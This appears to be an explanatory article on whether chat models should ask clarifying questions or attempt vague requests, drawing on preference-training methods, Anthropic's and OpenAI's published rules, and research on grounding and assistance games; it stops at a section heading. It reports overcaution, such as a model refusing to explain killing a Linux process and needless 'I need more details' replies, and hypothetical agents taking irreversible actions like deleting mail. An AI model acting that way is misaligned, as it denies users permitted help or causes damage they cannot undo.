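# Why chat models ask for details instead of attempting vague requests, and whether preference training rewards it

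## What counts as asking too much, and how chat models are trained

Chat models are AI systems, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, that respond to requests in ordinary language. People often leave out details that a good answer depends on, and researchers call such requests underspecified. The model can guess the missing details and produce the work, ask the user for them first, or do some of each. Users complain about all three, for example when they wanted a draft and got a list of questions, or when the draft they got was generic. What a model does depends a good deal on its training, including the stage in which developers push it towards responses that people prefer.

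Take the request "write a speech for my boss's leaving party". The user has named the occasion and left out the boss's name, the reason for leaving, the length, the tone and any story worth telling. A chat model might respond in any of these ways:

- It asks for all five of those things and writes no speech.
- It replies "I need more details" and stops there.
- It writes a speech for a boss who is retiring after many years, though the user never mentioned retirement, and does not flag the guess.
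- It writes a speech, notes that it has assumed a retirement and a light tone, and asks whether the boss is in fact retiring.
- It writes a speech and then offers to make a shorter or funnier one.

### Attempts and questions

An attempt is a response that contains a usable version of what the user asked for, even if it rests on guesses. Every response above that contains a speech is an attempt, including the one with the invented retirement. A non-attempt is a response that contains no usable version for reasons other than safety, such as the list of questions or the bare "I need more details." A speech with a blank for the boss's name still counts as usable, because the user can fill it in within seconds. A page of tips on writing a leaving speech is a non-attempt, even though it neither asks nor refuses anything.

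A clarifying question is one the model asks to learn what the user meant or wants, either before doing the task or along with it. A single response can therefore contain both an attempt and a clarifying question. Herlihy, Neville and colleagues (2024), in *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots*, gave each response one label. Their main labels are refusing, responding directly, hedging (many answers, each for a different case), clarifying (up to three questions) and interrogating (more than three). The five questions about the boss would count as interrogating, while asking only for the name and the reason for leaving would count as clarifying. A speech followed by one question doesn't clearly fit any label, since a direct response in this scheme contains no questions. If a study allows only one label per response, its reported rate of asking depends on how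 it labels such cases. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026), a study of ambiguous questions, uses the safer method of recording separately whether a response refuses, whether it answers and whether it asks.

A model over-asks when it asks a question although an attempt would have served the user better, and under-asks when it guesses although a question would have been better. Neither error can be identified from the response alone, because both depend on how the alternative would have served that particular user. For example, a user who asks for a farewell speech for their boss may have to speak in ten minutes and want only an outline to improvise from, so five questions would frustrate them. But if the boss has just lost the job in a reorganisation, a cheerful speech about a well-earned retirement would be worse than useless, and one question would have prevented it.

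The amount and kind of missing information also matter. Herlihy and colleagues define underspecification as a gap between the user's goal and the user's words, where the same words fit several goals and the model cannot determine for certain which one the user has. They call the gap critical when a model could hardly write a high-quality response without the missing factors, and minor when it could. In the speech, the boss's name is a minor gap and the reason for leaving is arguably a critical one. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compares the first and last versions of questions that researchers put to a deep research agent, a system that searches the literature and writes long reports with citations. The details users had left out at first mostly concerned scope (time, place, population), precise terminology and preferences about the answer. The speech request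 lacks some of these, such as tone, but it also lacks facts that exist only in the user's memory and can't be found by searching, which a research question usually doesn't need.

Some questions would be needless for almost any user. *RankJudge* (2026), a tool that generates conversations with planted flaws, calls them "performative clarification requests". *Ambig-DS* (2026), a benchmark for models that carry out data-science tasks, sorts unnecessary questions into fishing for style preferences, restating what the user has already made plain, and straying outside the task. For the speech, a model might ask about heading styles, whether the occasion is a leaving party, or the catering. On ambiguous tasks, the benchmark also separates models that silently choose a default from models that ask about the wrong thing. A model would be asking about the wrong thing if it checked the tone of the speech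 but made up a retirement, a detail it needed to ask about.

### Refusals, unanswerable questions and small talk

A safety refusal also leaves the user without an answer, but because the model treats the request as harmful, sometimes wrongly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert's textbook on the training methods described below, reproduces a well-known 2023 exchange in which a user asked how to kill a Linux process (stop a running program) and the model declined to help harm "any other living being". The user's request was not missing any important details. Such failures result from how a developer sets the boundary between safe and unsafe requests, so teaching a model when to ask for details would not fix them.

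A model is also not asking too much when it declines a question that has no answer, or none that the model knows. *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) instructs models to answer, clarify or abstain. They should clarify when the user can supply missing information, and abstain when the question is clear enough but they don't know the answer. For example, a user might ask what their boss's successor will say at next year's party. The question is clear, and no further detail from the user would help. A stricter version of the instructions tells models to answer a question with several plausible readings, rather than ask which was meant, if they could not reliably give a different answer for any of the other readings.

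A model's claim that it doesn't have enough information can be untrue. *RankJudge* lists needless refusal, where the answer is in material the model already has, as a separate flaw from failing to clarify. If the user had pasted in the boss's farewell email, "I need more details" would look much worse.

Follow-up questions are harder to separate from clarifying ones. *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes the two in its study of grounding acts, the moves people make in conversation to build a shared understanding. When a student says she is the leader of her class, something like a president or mayor, and the teacher asks "Oh, like a head girl?", the teacher is clarifying what the student meant. When someone says that friends are upset about her new job and a supporter asks whether she is happy about it, the supporter has understood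 and is following up to hear more. The paper borrows a test from the linguists Benotti and Blackburn, in which a question that sounds awkward with "O.K." in front of it is probably a clarification.

The test draws the line more narrowly than most work on chat models does. "O.K. What tone would you like?" sounds natural, but the answer changes the speech, and a question about tone is a clarifying question in the sense defined above. For requests for a piece of work, it is more useful to check whether the work depends on the user's answer. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, includes an approved reply to a user who wonders whether it is all right to celebrate Independence Day. The reply says yes, gives reasons and ends by asking whether the user has anything special planned. That question keeps the conversation going, but nothing in the reply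 depends on the answer.

Closing offers come after the model has done the work and propose more of it. In another of OpenAI's sample replies, the model compares adopting a dog with buying one from a breeder, then asks whether the user would like more information on either. Users may find such endings tiresome, and OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe a March 2026 update that cut back teaser phrases such as "If you want…". Still, the user already has the answer and can ignore the offer. If the model asks "Would you like me to write the speech?" without having written one, the question is phrased like a closing offer but counts as a non-attempt.

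### How developers make a chat model

In the first stage, pretraining, developers train a neural network to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. This produces a base model, which can continue almost any text but hasn't been specifically trained to carry out requests. It might well continue the line about the boss's leaving party with a second request, or with a stranger's forum reply.

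Next, the developers fine-tune the base model on requests paired with responses worth imitating. According to Lambert, this stage used roughly 10,000 examples, mostly written by people, for InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose recipe became the template around the time ChatGPT appeared. Tülu 3, a later model with a fully public recipe, used about a million, most of them generated by other models. The model can already learn habits for handling vague requests at this stage. If every vague request in the examples gets a finished draft, the model has no examples of asking for details to imitate.

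Imitation is limited as a training method because nobody can write down an exact rule for what makes one answer better than another. Lambert explains that developers use preference data in place of that rule. A labeller, who may be a person or another model, sees one prompt with two responses and marks the better one. For the leaving speech, the two responses might be the list of five questions and the speech about a retirement.

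The developers use many thousands of these pairs to train a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single score. Training adjusts this network until preferred responses tend to score higher than rejected ones. The difference between two scores represents the odds that a labeller would choose the first response over the second.

In the optimisation stage, the chat model writes responses to a fresh set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm changes the chat model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Developers add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, because the reward model only approximates what users want. According to Lambert, without enough restraint the score keeps rising while the answers get worse.

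In the standard version of this set-up, as Lambert points out, a prompt and a single response make up a complete episode, and the response has no effect on which prompt comes next. A clarifying question is useful because the user's reply leads to a better speech, but the standard set-up includes neither the reply nor the later speech. The list of five questions is scored as it stands, and so is the finished speech. Developers can train on longer conversations, but they have to extend the set-up to do so.

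Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which dates from May 2023, uses the same pairs without a separate reward model. It uses two copies of the chat model, one frozen and one in training. For each response in a pair, it calculates the ratio of the probability the copy in training gives that response to the probability the frozen copy gives it. It then adjusts the copy in training to raise the preferred response's ratio relative to the rejected one's. Lambert stresses that DPO still has a reward, but an implicit one given by this ratio.

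Preference training includes both DPO and reinforcement learning with a reward model, which also differ in where their responses come from. In ordinary DPO, the responses come from a fixed collection, often written by earlier or other models, while reinforcement learning scores what the chat model has just written. DPO therefore compares asking with drafting directly only if the collection contains pairs with a question on one side and a draft on the other. In reinforcement learning, the reward model scores a question whenever the chat model produces one, even if the reward model's own training included hardly any questions.

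Current recipes have more stages than this. Many add reinforcement learning on problems with answers that a program can check, such as mathematics and code. A clarifying question cannot earn a reward on a mathematics problem checked this way. Some developers also train several specialist models and then merge their skills into one. Lambert says the companies behind the leading models have not published the full details, which limits what outsiders can say about why a particular product does or does not ask for details.

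### Two disputes

People disagree about what a model should do with a vague request. *Clarification Is Not Enough* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks what to pack for a trip without naming a destination or season. The model can produce a long generic list or a wrong one, or it can ask and risk annoying the user. OpenAI's guidance depends on the case. The October 2025 version of its Model Spec tells models to weigh the consequences of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of a question. It says a model "typically should take a stab at fulfilling the request" unless the consequences of a wrong guess would be too serious or the task is too ambiguous or difficult. If someone asks about popular colleges in Rochester, the model should list those in Rochester, New York, and invite the user to say if they meant a different Rochester. Asking which Rochester they meant before answering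 counts as a violation. If someone wants help with a Valentine's card for a husband, the model should ask about tone and shared memories, and writing a finished, generic card counts as a violation.

The leaving speech falls between these cases. As with the card, its best material is in the user's head. But a plain, serviceable speech is more useful to a nervous speaker than a similar love letter is to a husband, and OpenAI's general rule seems to favour writing one. The balance shifts again for agents, models that carry out long tasks with little supervision. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) expects them to fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling real-world side effects.

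The other dispute is whether preference training pushes models towards asking or away from it. Herlihy and colleagues suspect that it pushes them away. Labellers usually judge a single response without seeing how the conversation would continue, and next to a complete farewell speech for a boss, a list of questions can look unhelpful. Labellers also don't know the boss, so they are badly placed to notice that the speech is wrong. Shaikh and colleagues start from a related hypothesis, that training models to act directly on instructions makes them assume an understanding that people would first establish.

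Users who complain of constant questions tend to suspect the opposite, that preference training rewards asking, and it could. If a developer told its labellers to mark down invented facts, they might well choose the five questions over a retirement speech with made-up details, and a reward model would learn to score questions highly. The algorithms allow either outcome. The result depends on whether labellers preferred the response that asked questions or the one that wrote the speech.

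## The case for attempting first

Anthropic and OpenAI, the companies behind Claude and ChatGPT, have both told their models in writing to attempt most vague requests before asking about them. The argument is roughly that most of the details people leave out are minor, and a sensible guess covers them. A draft shows users what they want better than a list of questions does, and they can correct a wrong guess in a sentence. Questions make every user wait, and people who get too many start confirming without reading. The companies publish their rules in more detail than their reasons, so parts of this argument are only implicit in the rules.

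### Anthropic's instructions to Claude

A system prompt is text that a developer places before every conversation, usually hidden from the user. Anthropic publishes the ones for Claude's website and mobile apps in *System Prompts*. In the prompt for Claude Opus 4.7, dated 16 April 2026, Anthropic writes that when a request leaves out minor details, "the person typically wants Claude to make a reasonable attempt now" and doesn't want to be interviewed. It adds that Claude should ask first only when it can't answer without the missing information, for example when a request mentions an attachment that isn't there.

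If a tool could supply the missing detail, Claude should try it before asking the user. It might search the web, look up the user's location or check a calendar. It should also finish what it starts, including repeating a search that went wrong and addressing every part of a multi-part question. The next section of the prompt favours action even more strongly. If a user asks Claude to post an update in the team wiki, a draft in the chat doesn't count as doing the task, and Claude should first look for a connected service that would let it post.

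Under these rules, Claude would write the boss's leaving speech straight away, because it doesn't need to know why the boss is leaving. If the user had connected their email, Claude might search it for the farewell announcement first.

In *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, the programmer Willison (2026) compared the two system prompts and found that the section was new in Opus 4.7. Anthropic's prompt for Opus 4.5 had already told Claude to do its best with an ambiguous query before asking for clarification, and to avoid overwhelming people with more than one question per response. The Opus 4.7 prompt kept those sentences and added the stricter section.

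Six weeks later the section was gone, and Anthropic's *System Prompts for Claude Opus 4.8* (May 2026) has just one sentence on the subject, which limits Claude to one question and advises it to try answering first. Part of the rule about tools remains elsewhere in that prompt. If a user asks whether "my team" won last night, Claude should search its tools for the team before asking which one it is. Anthropic's *System Prompts for Claude Fable 5* (June 2026) keeps the single sentence. Anthropic's *System Prompts for Claude Fable 5.1* (September 2026) drops the limit of one question, though Claude still "tries to address even an ambiguous query before asking for clarification".

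The limit appears again, with an exception, in the 9 November revision of Anthropic's *System Prompt for Claude Opus 5* (2026). If a user asks how much of an over-the-counter medicine to give a child and mentions neither age nor weight, Claude must ask for both, even though it could answer by setting out the label's whole dosing chart. Anthropic's reason is that with infants and toddlers "a small error can cause real harm". The Opus 4.7 prompt used a different test, which depended on whether Claude could answer and did not mention the harm a wrong answer could do.

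Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), a much longer statement of how Claude should behave and why, is more even-handed. It warns that being unhelpful is never automatically safe and usually has a downside. It tells Claude to look for the most plausible interpretation of a request, neither too literal nor too liberal. Someone who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several to choose from, while someone who wants an essay to flow better probably doesn't want its content rewritten. But it also warns Claude against assuming too much about what users "really" want, and tells it to ask "in cases of genuine ambiguity". That is a lower bar for asking than the Opus 4.7 prompt sets. The speech request is ambiguous about why the boss is leaving, so the constitution arguably allows a question where the prompt called for a draft.

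### OpenAI's Model Spec

The first version of OpenAI's Model Spec, from May 2024, included the default "Ask clarifying questions when necessary", according to the blogger thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec*. In February 2025, OpenAI published a revision that its *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) calls a major update. The rule had become "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate", according to thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. The new heading puts assumptions first and makes questions one of two tools. The rule is a guideline, the lowest level of authority in the document, so context alone can override it. A user can override it explicitly by saying "interview me before you write anything", and may do so implicitly by willingly answering many questions.

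The October 2025 version keeps this approach and adds detail. Its section on stating assumptions contains the advice to take a stab at most requests, along with the Rochester and Valentine's card examples described earlier. Elsewhere, OpenAI tells the model that when a user's intent is unclear, for instance when someone pastes in an error message without comment, it should give "a robust answer or a safe guess if it can", state its assumptions and ask questions as appropriate. A robust answer is presumably one that serves the user under several readings of the request, and a safe guess one that does little damage if it is wrong. OpenAI also tells the model to assume that users want roughly what "an average, reasonable human being" would want, and so to avoid trivial questions.

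The advice changes when the model is working as an agent. If the user's goals are unclear, it should err on the side of caution and limit the expected harm from actions it cannot undo. In OpenAI's example, a user asks the model to plan and book a business trip to London. In the approved reply, the model assumes non-stop flights, proposes a budget of $4,000, and lists these with the other planned bookings so the user can correct them before it books anything. Another user asks the model to delete old promotional emails and cancel unread newsletters. In the approved reply, the model offers to archive the emails instead and to show the list of newsletters first.

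In both replies, the model fills in most of the details itself instead of opening with a list of open-ended questions, so the user only has to object to the wrong ones. In the email case, it also changes the action so that a mistake would be easy to reverse. OpenAI doesn't require this kind of check for every action. If a user has switched on automatic code changes in a coding app and asks the model to fix a memory leak, it should do so without checking first.

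### Are most gaps minor?

Anthropic claims in the Opus 4.7 prompt that users "typically" want an attempt first, but the prompt gives no figures to support this. The claim is plausible for everyday requests, where users can often adjust the answer themselves. For example, someone who asks for a chicken recipe without saying how many people are coming can halve the recipe if it makes too much.

It is less plausible for requests that depend on the user's own life, where the two companies' rules differ. OpenAI wants the model to ask before it writes the Valentine's card. A Claude model that kept strictly to the Opus 4.7 test would write the card, because anyone can write one without knowing the couple. The companies agree about requests with trivial gaps and requests that nobody could answer, but they differ over requests that a model can answer only badly. Herlihy and colleagues' line between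 minor and critical gaps falls among these requests, and Anthropic's section has no separate instruction for the critical ones.

OpenAI's assumption about the average person also helps more with missing preferences than with missing facts. Most people want a leaving speech to be short and fairly warm, but knowing why bosses usually leave doesn't tell the model why this one is leaving. Tools can find some missing facts, which lets the model answer more requests without asking a question. Searches can have side effects, though, and OpenAI counts a web request that contains sensitive personal data as one to be careful about.

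### Does a draft show people what they want?

Users often can't say what tone they want until they have read something in the wrong one. The argument for attempting first depends on this, though neither company states it. Users can react to a draft of a speech more easily than they can answer "formal or informal?" before seeing one.

Fable 5.1's system prompt includes a sample request for a child's birthday banner with a fast blue hedgehog. Willison (2026) tried that request on the model in *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*. Claude declined to draw Sonic, drew a skateboarding axolotl instead, and then offered to add the boy's name or age or to match the colours to the party. A parent would see at once that the banner lacked a name. Willison thought the drawing was "not very good", and Claude was following a script in its prompt, so the example illustrates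 attempting first but doesn't show that it works better than asking.

A draft also reveals only some kinds of gap. A missing name is obvious on a birthday banner, but nothing in a smooth leaving speech shows the user that a personal story is missing. The question "Is there a story people would enjoy?" would have prompted one. Users may also settle for the first version because it is already there and good enough. For some work, Anthropic's *Working with Claude Fable 5 in Claude Cowork* suggests telling Claude to ask everything it needs to know before it starts.

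### Is a wrong draft cheap to correct?

When the output is short and easy to check, correcting a wrong guess is usually about as easy as answering a question first. Suppose a user asks for a two-minute speech for a departing boss, and the model assumes she is retiring. The user reads the speech, types "she isn't retiring, she's moving to Leeds", and gets a new one. Answering a question about why she was leaving would have taken about as much typing, and users whose boss is retiring don't have to type anything more. This is the strongest part of the case for attempting first.

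Both companies abandon the principle when those conditions fail. Another message cannot undo a wrong dose that a parent has already given a child, or restore emails that the model has permanently deleted. OpenAI has a general rule for irreversible actions, while Anthropic's rule covers only children's medicine. The Opus 4.7 section has no condition about reversibility, even though the prompt encourages Claude to send messages and post updates through connected services, where colleagues may read a mistaken post before anyone corrects it.

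A wrong guess wastes more time when the output is long. If Claude spends twenty minutes on a market report about the wrong country, the user loses those twenty minutes and the time it takes to find the mistake. Whether a question would have been worth asking depends on how likely the wrong guess was and how much time it wasted.

### Do too many questions make people careless?

OpenAI makes this point about permission to act. Asking for approval of every trivial step could "habituate the user to automatically confirming all requests", and the user would then approve an important one without checking it. OpenAI presents this as a risk and gives no measurements, but it is plausible given how often people click through cookie notices without reading them.

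The worry about careless confirmation doesn't apply well to the questions a chat model asks about a speech. A user can approve a file deletion without reading the request, but cannot answer "Why is your boss leaving?" by pressing yes. Open questions may irritate people into abandoning the task, but that is a different problem. The worry fits yes-or-no questions better, and it counts just as much against long lists of assumptions. A user who gets a London itinerary that assumes non-stop flights and a certain budget can reply "go ahead" after reading only the first line.

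### The guesses a draft hides

The whole argument for attempting first relies on users noticing and correcting wrong guesses. The most serious objection is that they may not notice in time. If the model wrongly guesses that a speech is for a retirement, the draft will still read smoothly, and a user in a hurry may find the mistake only when reading it aloud. A question at least shows the user that the model is missing information.

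OpenAI addresses the danger of a wrong guess by having the model state its assumptions. A line above the speech saying "I've assumed she's retiring" takes the user a second to read and removes most of that danger. The Opus 4.7 section doesn't require such a line. It instructs Claude to make a reasonable attempt and complete it, and other parts of the prompt instruct Claude to keep its caveats brief, which would tend to discourage stating assumptions. Anthropic goes further in the Fable 5.1 prompt, asking that every word of a response add something. A stated assumption would meet that standard, but a model that has learned to be brief might still cut it.

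A model can state only the assumptions it recognises as guesses. If it takes for granted that a leaving party is for someone's retirement, it won't mention that assumption. Stated assumptions can also get separated from the work, for example when the user copies the speech into a document and sends it to a colleague to read out. These limits matter because attempting first is much easier to defend when the assumptions are stated.

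### What a rule reveals about a model

The Opus 4.7 section is some evidence that Claude had been asking too many questions. Anthropic added a stricter rule to a prompt that already had a milder one, which it would have had less reason to do if the milder rule had been enough. Commentators often make this kind of inference from system prompts. In notes on the prompts for Claude 4, Willison compared them to warning signs, which hint that somebody once did something stupid. Breunig (2026), in *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt*, describes some lines as hot fixes, meaning quick repairs for habits that Anthropic had not trained out in time.

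But companies add instructions for other reasons. Willison noticed that the rule against reproducing song lyrics appeared within days of news that two music publishers were suing Anthropic, and he doubted it was a coincidence. Anthropic added the section on acting and clarifying along with a system for finding tools, and much of the section explains when to use tools. Anthropic may have written it partly because Claude could now look up things it previously had to ask about. Even if Claude did ask too often by Anthropic's standards, we can't tell from the section how often, or whether preference training was the cause.

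The section's removal is just as hard to interpret. When Anthropic dropped a rule against saying "genuinely" and "honestly" from the Opus 4.7 prompt, Willison presumed that the new model no longer had the habit, but the Opus 4.8 prompt banned both words again six weeks later. Anthropic has also been shortening its instructions. *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models*, published by Anthropic, recommends letting Claude use judgement where developers used to give it rules, and Breunig points to a detailed passage on how many searches to run that Anthropic cut to a single sentence. Anthropic may have cut the rule about clarifying as part of this shortening, or the rule may still exist outside the published prompts, since Willison found that they leave out the instructions attached to particular tools and features. One of the tools he listed for Opus 4.7 is named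 "ask_user_input", which suggests that Anthropic expected Claude to keep asking users for some things.

Written rules are also an imperfect guide to what models do. OpenAI acknowledges that its released models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec. A direct test for Claude would be to send the same vague requests to Opus 4.7 with and without the section and count the questions it asks. Outsiders can run this test because Anthropic doesn't apply these prompts when developers use Claude through its API.

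## The case for asking first

A wrong guess can cause the user far more trouble than a question would, and the user may not notice it in time to stop the model. This argument for asking first is strongest for long tasks and irreversible actions, and weakest for short answers that the user can check quickly.

### Common ground

People in a conversation rely on common ground, the knowledge and assumptions they share and know that they share. *Contributing to Discourse* (Clark and Schaefer, 1989) argues that saying something isn't enough to add it to the common ground. Suppose Ann tells Bob "She's leaving", meaning that Connie is leaving her job. Bob may think she means Diane, or that Connie is leaving her husband. If he does and neither of them checks, whatever they say next builds on the misunderstanding.

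In Clark and Schaefer's model, the speaker presents an utterance and the listener gives some evidence of having understood it. They are done when both believe the listener has understood well enough "for current purposes". A nod may be enough in gossip, but people taking down a telephone number often repeat it back. A listener who is unsure can ask. In one recorded British conversation, a speaker asks what to do about "this boy". The other asks a one-word question, "Duveen?", and answers only after the first speaker confirms the name.

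Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, give another reason to ask early. Mistakes "tend to snowball", because a failure to understand one utterance is likely to undermine the next, and some mistakes can't be repaired. If a model assumes that a departing boss is retiring, and the user then asks for a card, a toast and a gift list, all three may repeat the mistake.

Asking first isn't always better under this theory, though, because an answer also gives evidence of how the listener understood the question. In another of Clark and Schaefer's recordings, someone asks who "evaluates" a property and is told that the building society's surveyor does. He replies that he meant who decides the asking price. The wrong answer exposed the misunderstanding, and he cleared it up in one more turn. A model's draft can also expose a misunderstanding that the user can quickly correct, if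 the draft is short and the misreading is easy to see.

Clark and Brennan also argue that people try to minimise the combined work of both sides, which depends on the medium. In an experiment they discuss, tutors taught students to assemble a pump. On the telephone, tutors waited for the student to find a part before explaining what to do with it. At a keyboard, where each turn takes more effort, they named the part and gave the instruction in one message. Most chat users type too, so reaching an understanding through a string of single questions takes a lot of effort. A model that needs three answers might do better to ask for all three at once, which Anthropic's limit of one question per response would prevent. But Clark and Brennan also expected misunderstandings to be more common at a keyboard and to take more work to repair.

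### Professionals who ask before advising

Shaikh and colleagues cite mental-health support and teaching as work where asking matters. If a client shows signs of suicidal thinking, a professional asks questions to assess the risk. Skipping those questions can put the client in hospital unnecessarily, which may be traumatic and expensive for them. A teacher who misunderstands a student is likely to give irrelevant feedback.

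The class leader was taking an English lesson, so when her teacher asked "Oh, like a head girl?", the question checked her meaning and gave her the English term. GPT-3.5, given the same conversation, replied pleasantly that this was great to hear and that leading a class is a big responsibility, which would have taught her nothing.

Even so, the human helpers in these conversations didn't often ask clarifying questions, which made up about 4% of the teachers' messages and 3% of the emotional supporters'. GPT-3.5 asked even fewer. The supporters followed up far more often than they asked for clarification, in 28% of their messages. They were crowd workers, so their figures don't show what trained counsellors do. The comparison with chat models is looser for requests like the leaving speech, because being asked questions may itself help someone who is upset, while questions about a speech help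 only once the speech is written.

### The same words from different people

A friend who hears "Who is the highest paid football player?" probably knows which sport you follow, but a chat model usually doesn't, and people all over the world send it the same words. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, asked three models this question in May 2024, and none of them checked which sport the user meant. GPT-4 named Cristiano Ronaldo and Karim Benzema, at around €200 million a year each. Claude 3 Sonnet named Kylian Mbappé, at around €72 million. Gemini named Joe Burrow, an American football quarterback, at $55 million.

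Suppose 70 of every 100 people who ask this mean soccer. A model that always answers about soccer fails the other 30, however much it knows about salaries. If it asks which sport they mean, it can satisfy all 100, though each conversation takes an extra turn. Asking whether to count sponsorship money instead would not help those 30. Zhang and colleagues therefore judge a question by how many users end up with the answer they wanted, and prefer a direct answer when it does equally well.

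The test questions came from real Google searches, and annotators had marked 1,172 of the 1,960 as ambiguous, with an average of 3.7 acceptable answers each. That count overstates how many warrant a clarifying question. For example, a question about when the Soviet Union first tested an atomic bomb counts as ambiguous because the annotators accepted both the date and "7:00 a.m."

The football question is also a fairly weak example of the need to ask. Gemini mentioned the NFL and Claude wrote "soccer" in brackets, so a user who meant the other sport would notice immediately. A model could also name the best-paid player in each sport, and Zhang and colleagues accept that giving several answers may be better when a question has only a few possible meanings. This works much less well for longer pieces of writing, because few users would want four complete leaving speeches for a retirement, a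 redundancy, a new job and an illness.

### Learning the goal as part of the task

Another argument starts from what it means to help someone whose goal you don't know. Researchers formalise this as an assistance game, in which a user and an assistant receive the same reward but only the user knows what it depends on. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, trace the idea to papers from 2014 and 2016. In their version, the two players try to make the expected value of this sum of rewards as large as possible:

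$$r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots + \gamma^{T-1} r_T$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward the user and the assistant share at step $t$, and $T$ is the number of steps. Each reward depends on the situation at that step, on what they both do, and on the user's goal, $\theta$. The assistant never sees $\theta$ and has to infer it from what has happened so far. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

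For the leaving speech, $\theta$ would include why the boss is going and what tone the user wants. Asking a question earns no immediate reward, but the assistant learns more about $\theta$ from the reply, so the speech it writes next earns more. Asking is the better choice whenever this improvement outweighs the delay, which the discount factor accounts for. The assistant needs no separate rule about politeness or caution. Standard preference training scores one response at a time, so it leaves out this improvement.

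A 2022 workshop paper by Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and Krueger, *Assistance with large language models*, applied the idea to GPT-3. They fine-tuned it on dialogues in which a helper clarifies vague factual questions and answers clear ones directly. It then answered 16.1% of vague questions correctly, against 14.0% for a version that couldn't ask. When they forced it to answer directly, its score fell to 13.4%, so asking does seem to account for the small gain. Forcing the model to ask about clear questions cut its score from 24.2% to 20.5%, which the researchers blame partly on the user simulator, another copy of GPT-3 that answered the model's questions.

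Krasheninnikov and colleagues note that an assistant that can mix asking with acting asks only about preferences that matter to the current task, and tries to keep its options open in the meantime. Assistance games therefore don't imply that a model should open with a long interview. It could draft the parts of the speech that would suit any departure and ask about the rest.

Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant that asks no questions in words. It helps a player build a house in Minecraft without seeing the plan, which could be any of more than $10^{400}$ structures. When the player outlined a foundation, the assistant dug it out. When it built the walls too high and the player broke one block, it removed the other extra blocks. People needed substantially fewer actions with its help and rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human. A more standard training method produced an assistant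 that built almost nothing, because most of its early guesses were wrong and lost points.

These results support attempting and learning from corrections at least as much as they support asking. But corrections are unusually easy to make in Minecraft, where the player can see the walls going up and remove a block in one action. Answers given at the start can also go out of date if the user's goal changes, as it does in the repeated interactions that *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies.

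### Developers who want an interview

Anthropic told Claude in the Opus 4.7 prompt that people typically don't want to be interviewed first, and some developers replied online that they do. One makes the model interview them before it plans anything, and the interview takes precedence over everything else. The model saves the questions and answers in a file that the plan must include. Another said they sometimes learned from early questions that their whole approach was wrong, before they had a lot of code to review. A third compared guessing to a common failing of junior engineers, who can spend a week building on their first guess.

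One developer disagreed, saying they sometimes phrase instructions as leading questions and want Claude to act on them. People who comment on system prompts are not typical users, and these developers were mostly talking about code, while Anthropic wrote the prompt for its website and apps. One of them had found Opus 4.7 good at asking for clarification in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool.

Some developers have published their methods for having Claude interview them before it starts work. *Interview Me for Plan* (SilenNaihin, 2026) gives a short prompt that instructs Claude to ask about technical choices, the interface, concerns and trade-offs. The prompt also tells Claude to avoid obvious questions and to continue until the interview is complete, then write the plan. *How Claude Code's Interview Mode Changed My Workflow* recommends turning the interview into a detailed specification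 before planning or coding.

Very Good Ventures' *Stop Guessing, Start Asking* argues that Claude should ask which architecture and packages a developer prefers before it generates code for a mobile app, because the two choices depend heavily on each other and someone would otherwise have to rework the code. The article also warns that these questions become annoying on simple, clear tasks, such as adding a check for a missing value to one function.

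### Products that ask before they start

AI companies have designed some of their slower products to ask questions first. ChatGPT's deep research feature searches the web and writes a long report, which takes 5 to 30 minutes, according to TechCity. OpenAI's *Deep research in ChatGPT* says that the system may ask clarifying questions before it begins and that the user can edit its proposed research plan. Since an update in February 2026, users have been able to add topics or delete steps before the search starts.

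In Claude Code's plan mode, Claude explores the existing code and designs changes before making them. Anthropic gives Claude a tool called AskUserQuestion for tasks with several valid approaches. Claude presents its questions as multiple-choice options, which saves the user typing, and according to Anthropic's documentation, these questions are especially common in plan mode. The timing makes sense because, as Anthropic's *Best practices* points out, a developer may step away while Claude works. Claude needs to ask before they leave, since they can't answer questions or correct mistakes while they're gone.

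A proposed plan is a kind of draft that takes much less effort to produce than the finished work. If the plan says "Australian market" and the user wanted a report on Austria, the user can correct it in a few seconds. These products therefore draft a plan, which gives users something to react to, and ask about it before doing the full work. A few researchers have tried asking first for much smaller jobs. Tix and Binsted, in *Better Results Through Ambiguity Resolution*, ran a pilot study of a program that questions users before it writes an email or a letter.

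### When a correction comes too late

Users can often correct a draft, which is the main objection to asking first, but they can't correct a wrong assumption they don't notice. Zhang and colleagues' training data includes a question about the original singer of "How Am I Supposed to Live Without You". Laura Branigan recorded it first, and Michael Bolton made it popular. A user who wants the first singer and reads "Michael Bolton" has no reason to object, because the answer looks complete and the name is familiar.

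A mistake that is easy to see can still waste a lot of work. If a coding agent spends three hours building on the wrong kind of database, the developer may notice immediately on returning and still have to throw most of the code away.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues say clarifying beforehand matters most for high-stakes and irreversible actions. Suppose a user asks an agent to organise the boss's leaving party, and the agent emails an invitation to the whole company before the boss has told anyone about leaving. The user can apologise but can't undo the disclosure.

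A question prevents these failures only if the model asks about the right thing. A model that knows only Bolton's recording won't ask which singer the user means, just as it wouldn't list Bolton among its assumptions. Open questions help somewhat, since "Can you tell me about her leaving?" could reveal that the boss was made redundant, even if the model had never considered it. But every user has to answer the question before getting a speech, including those whose boss really is retiring.

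## When a question is worth its cost

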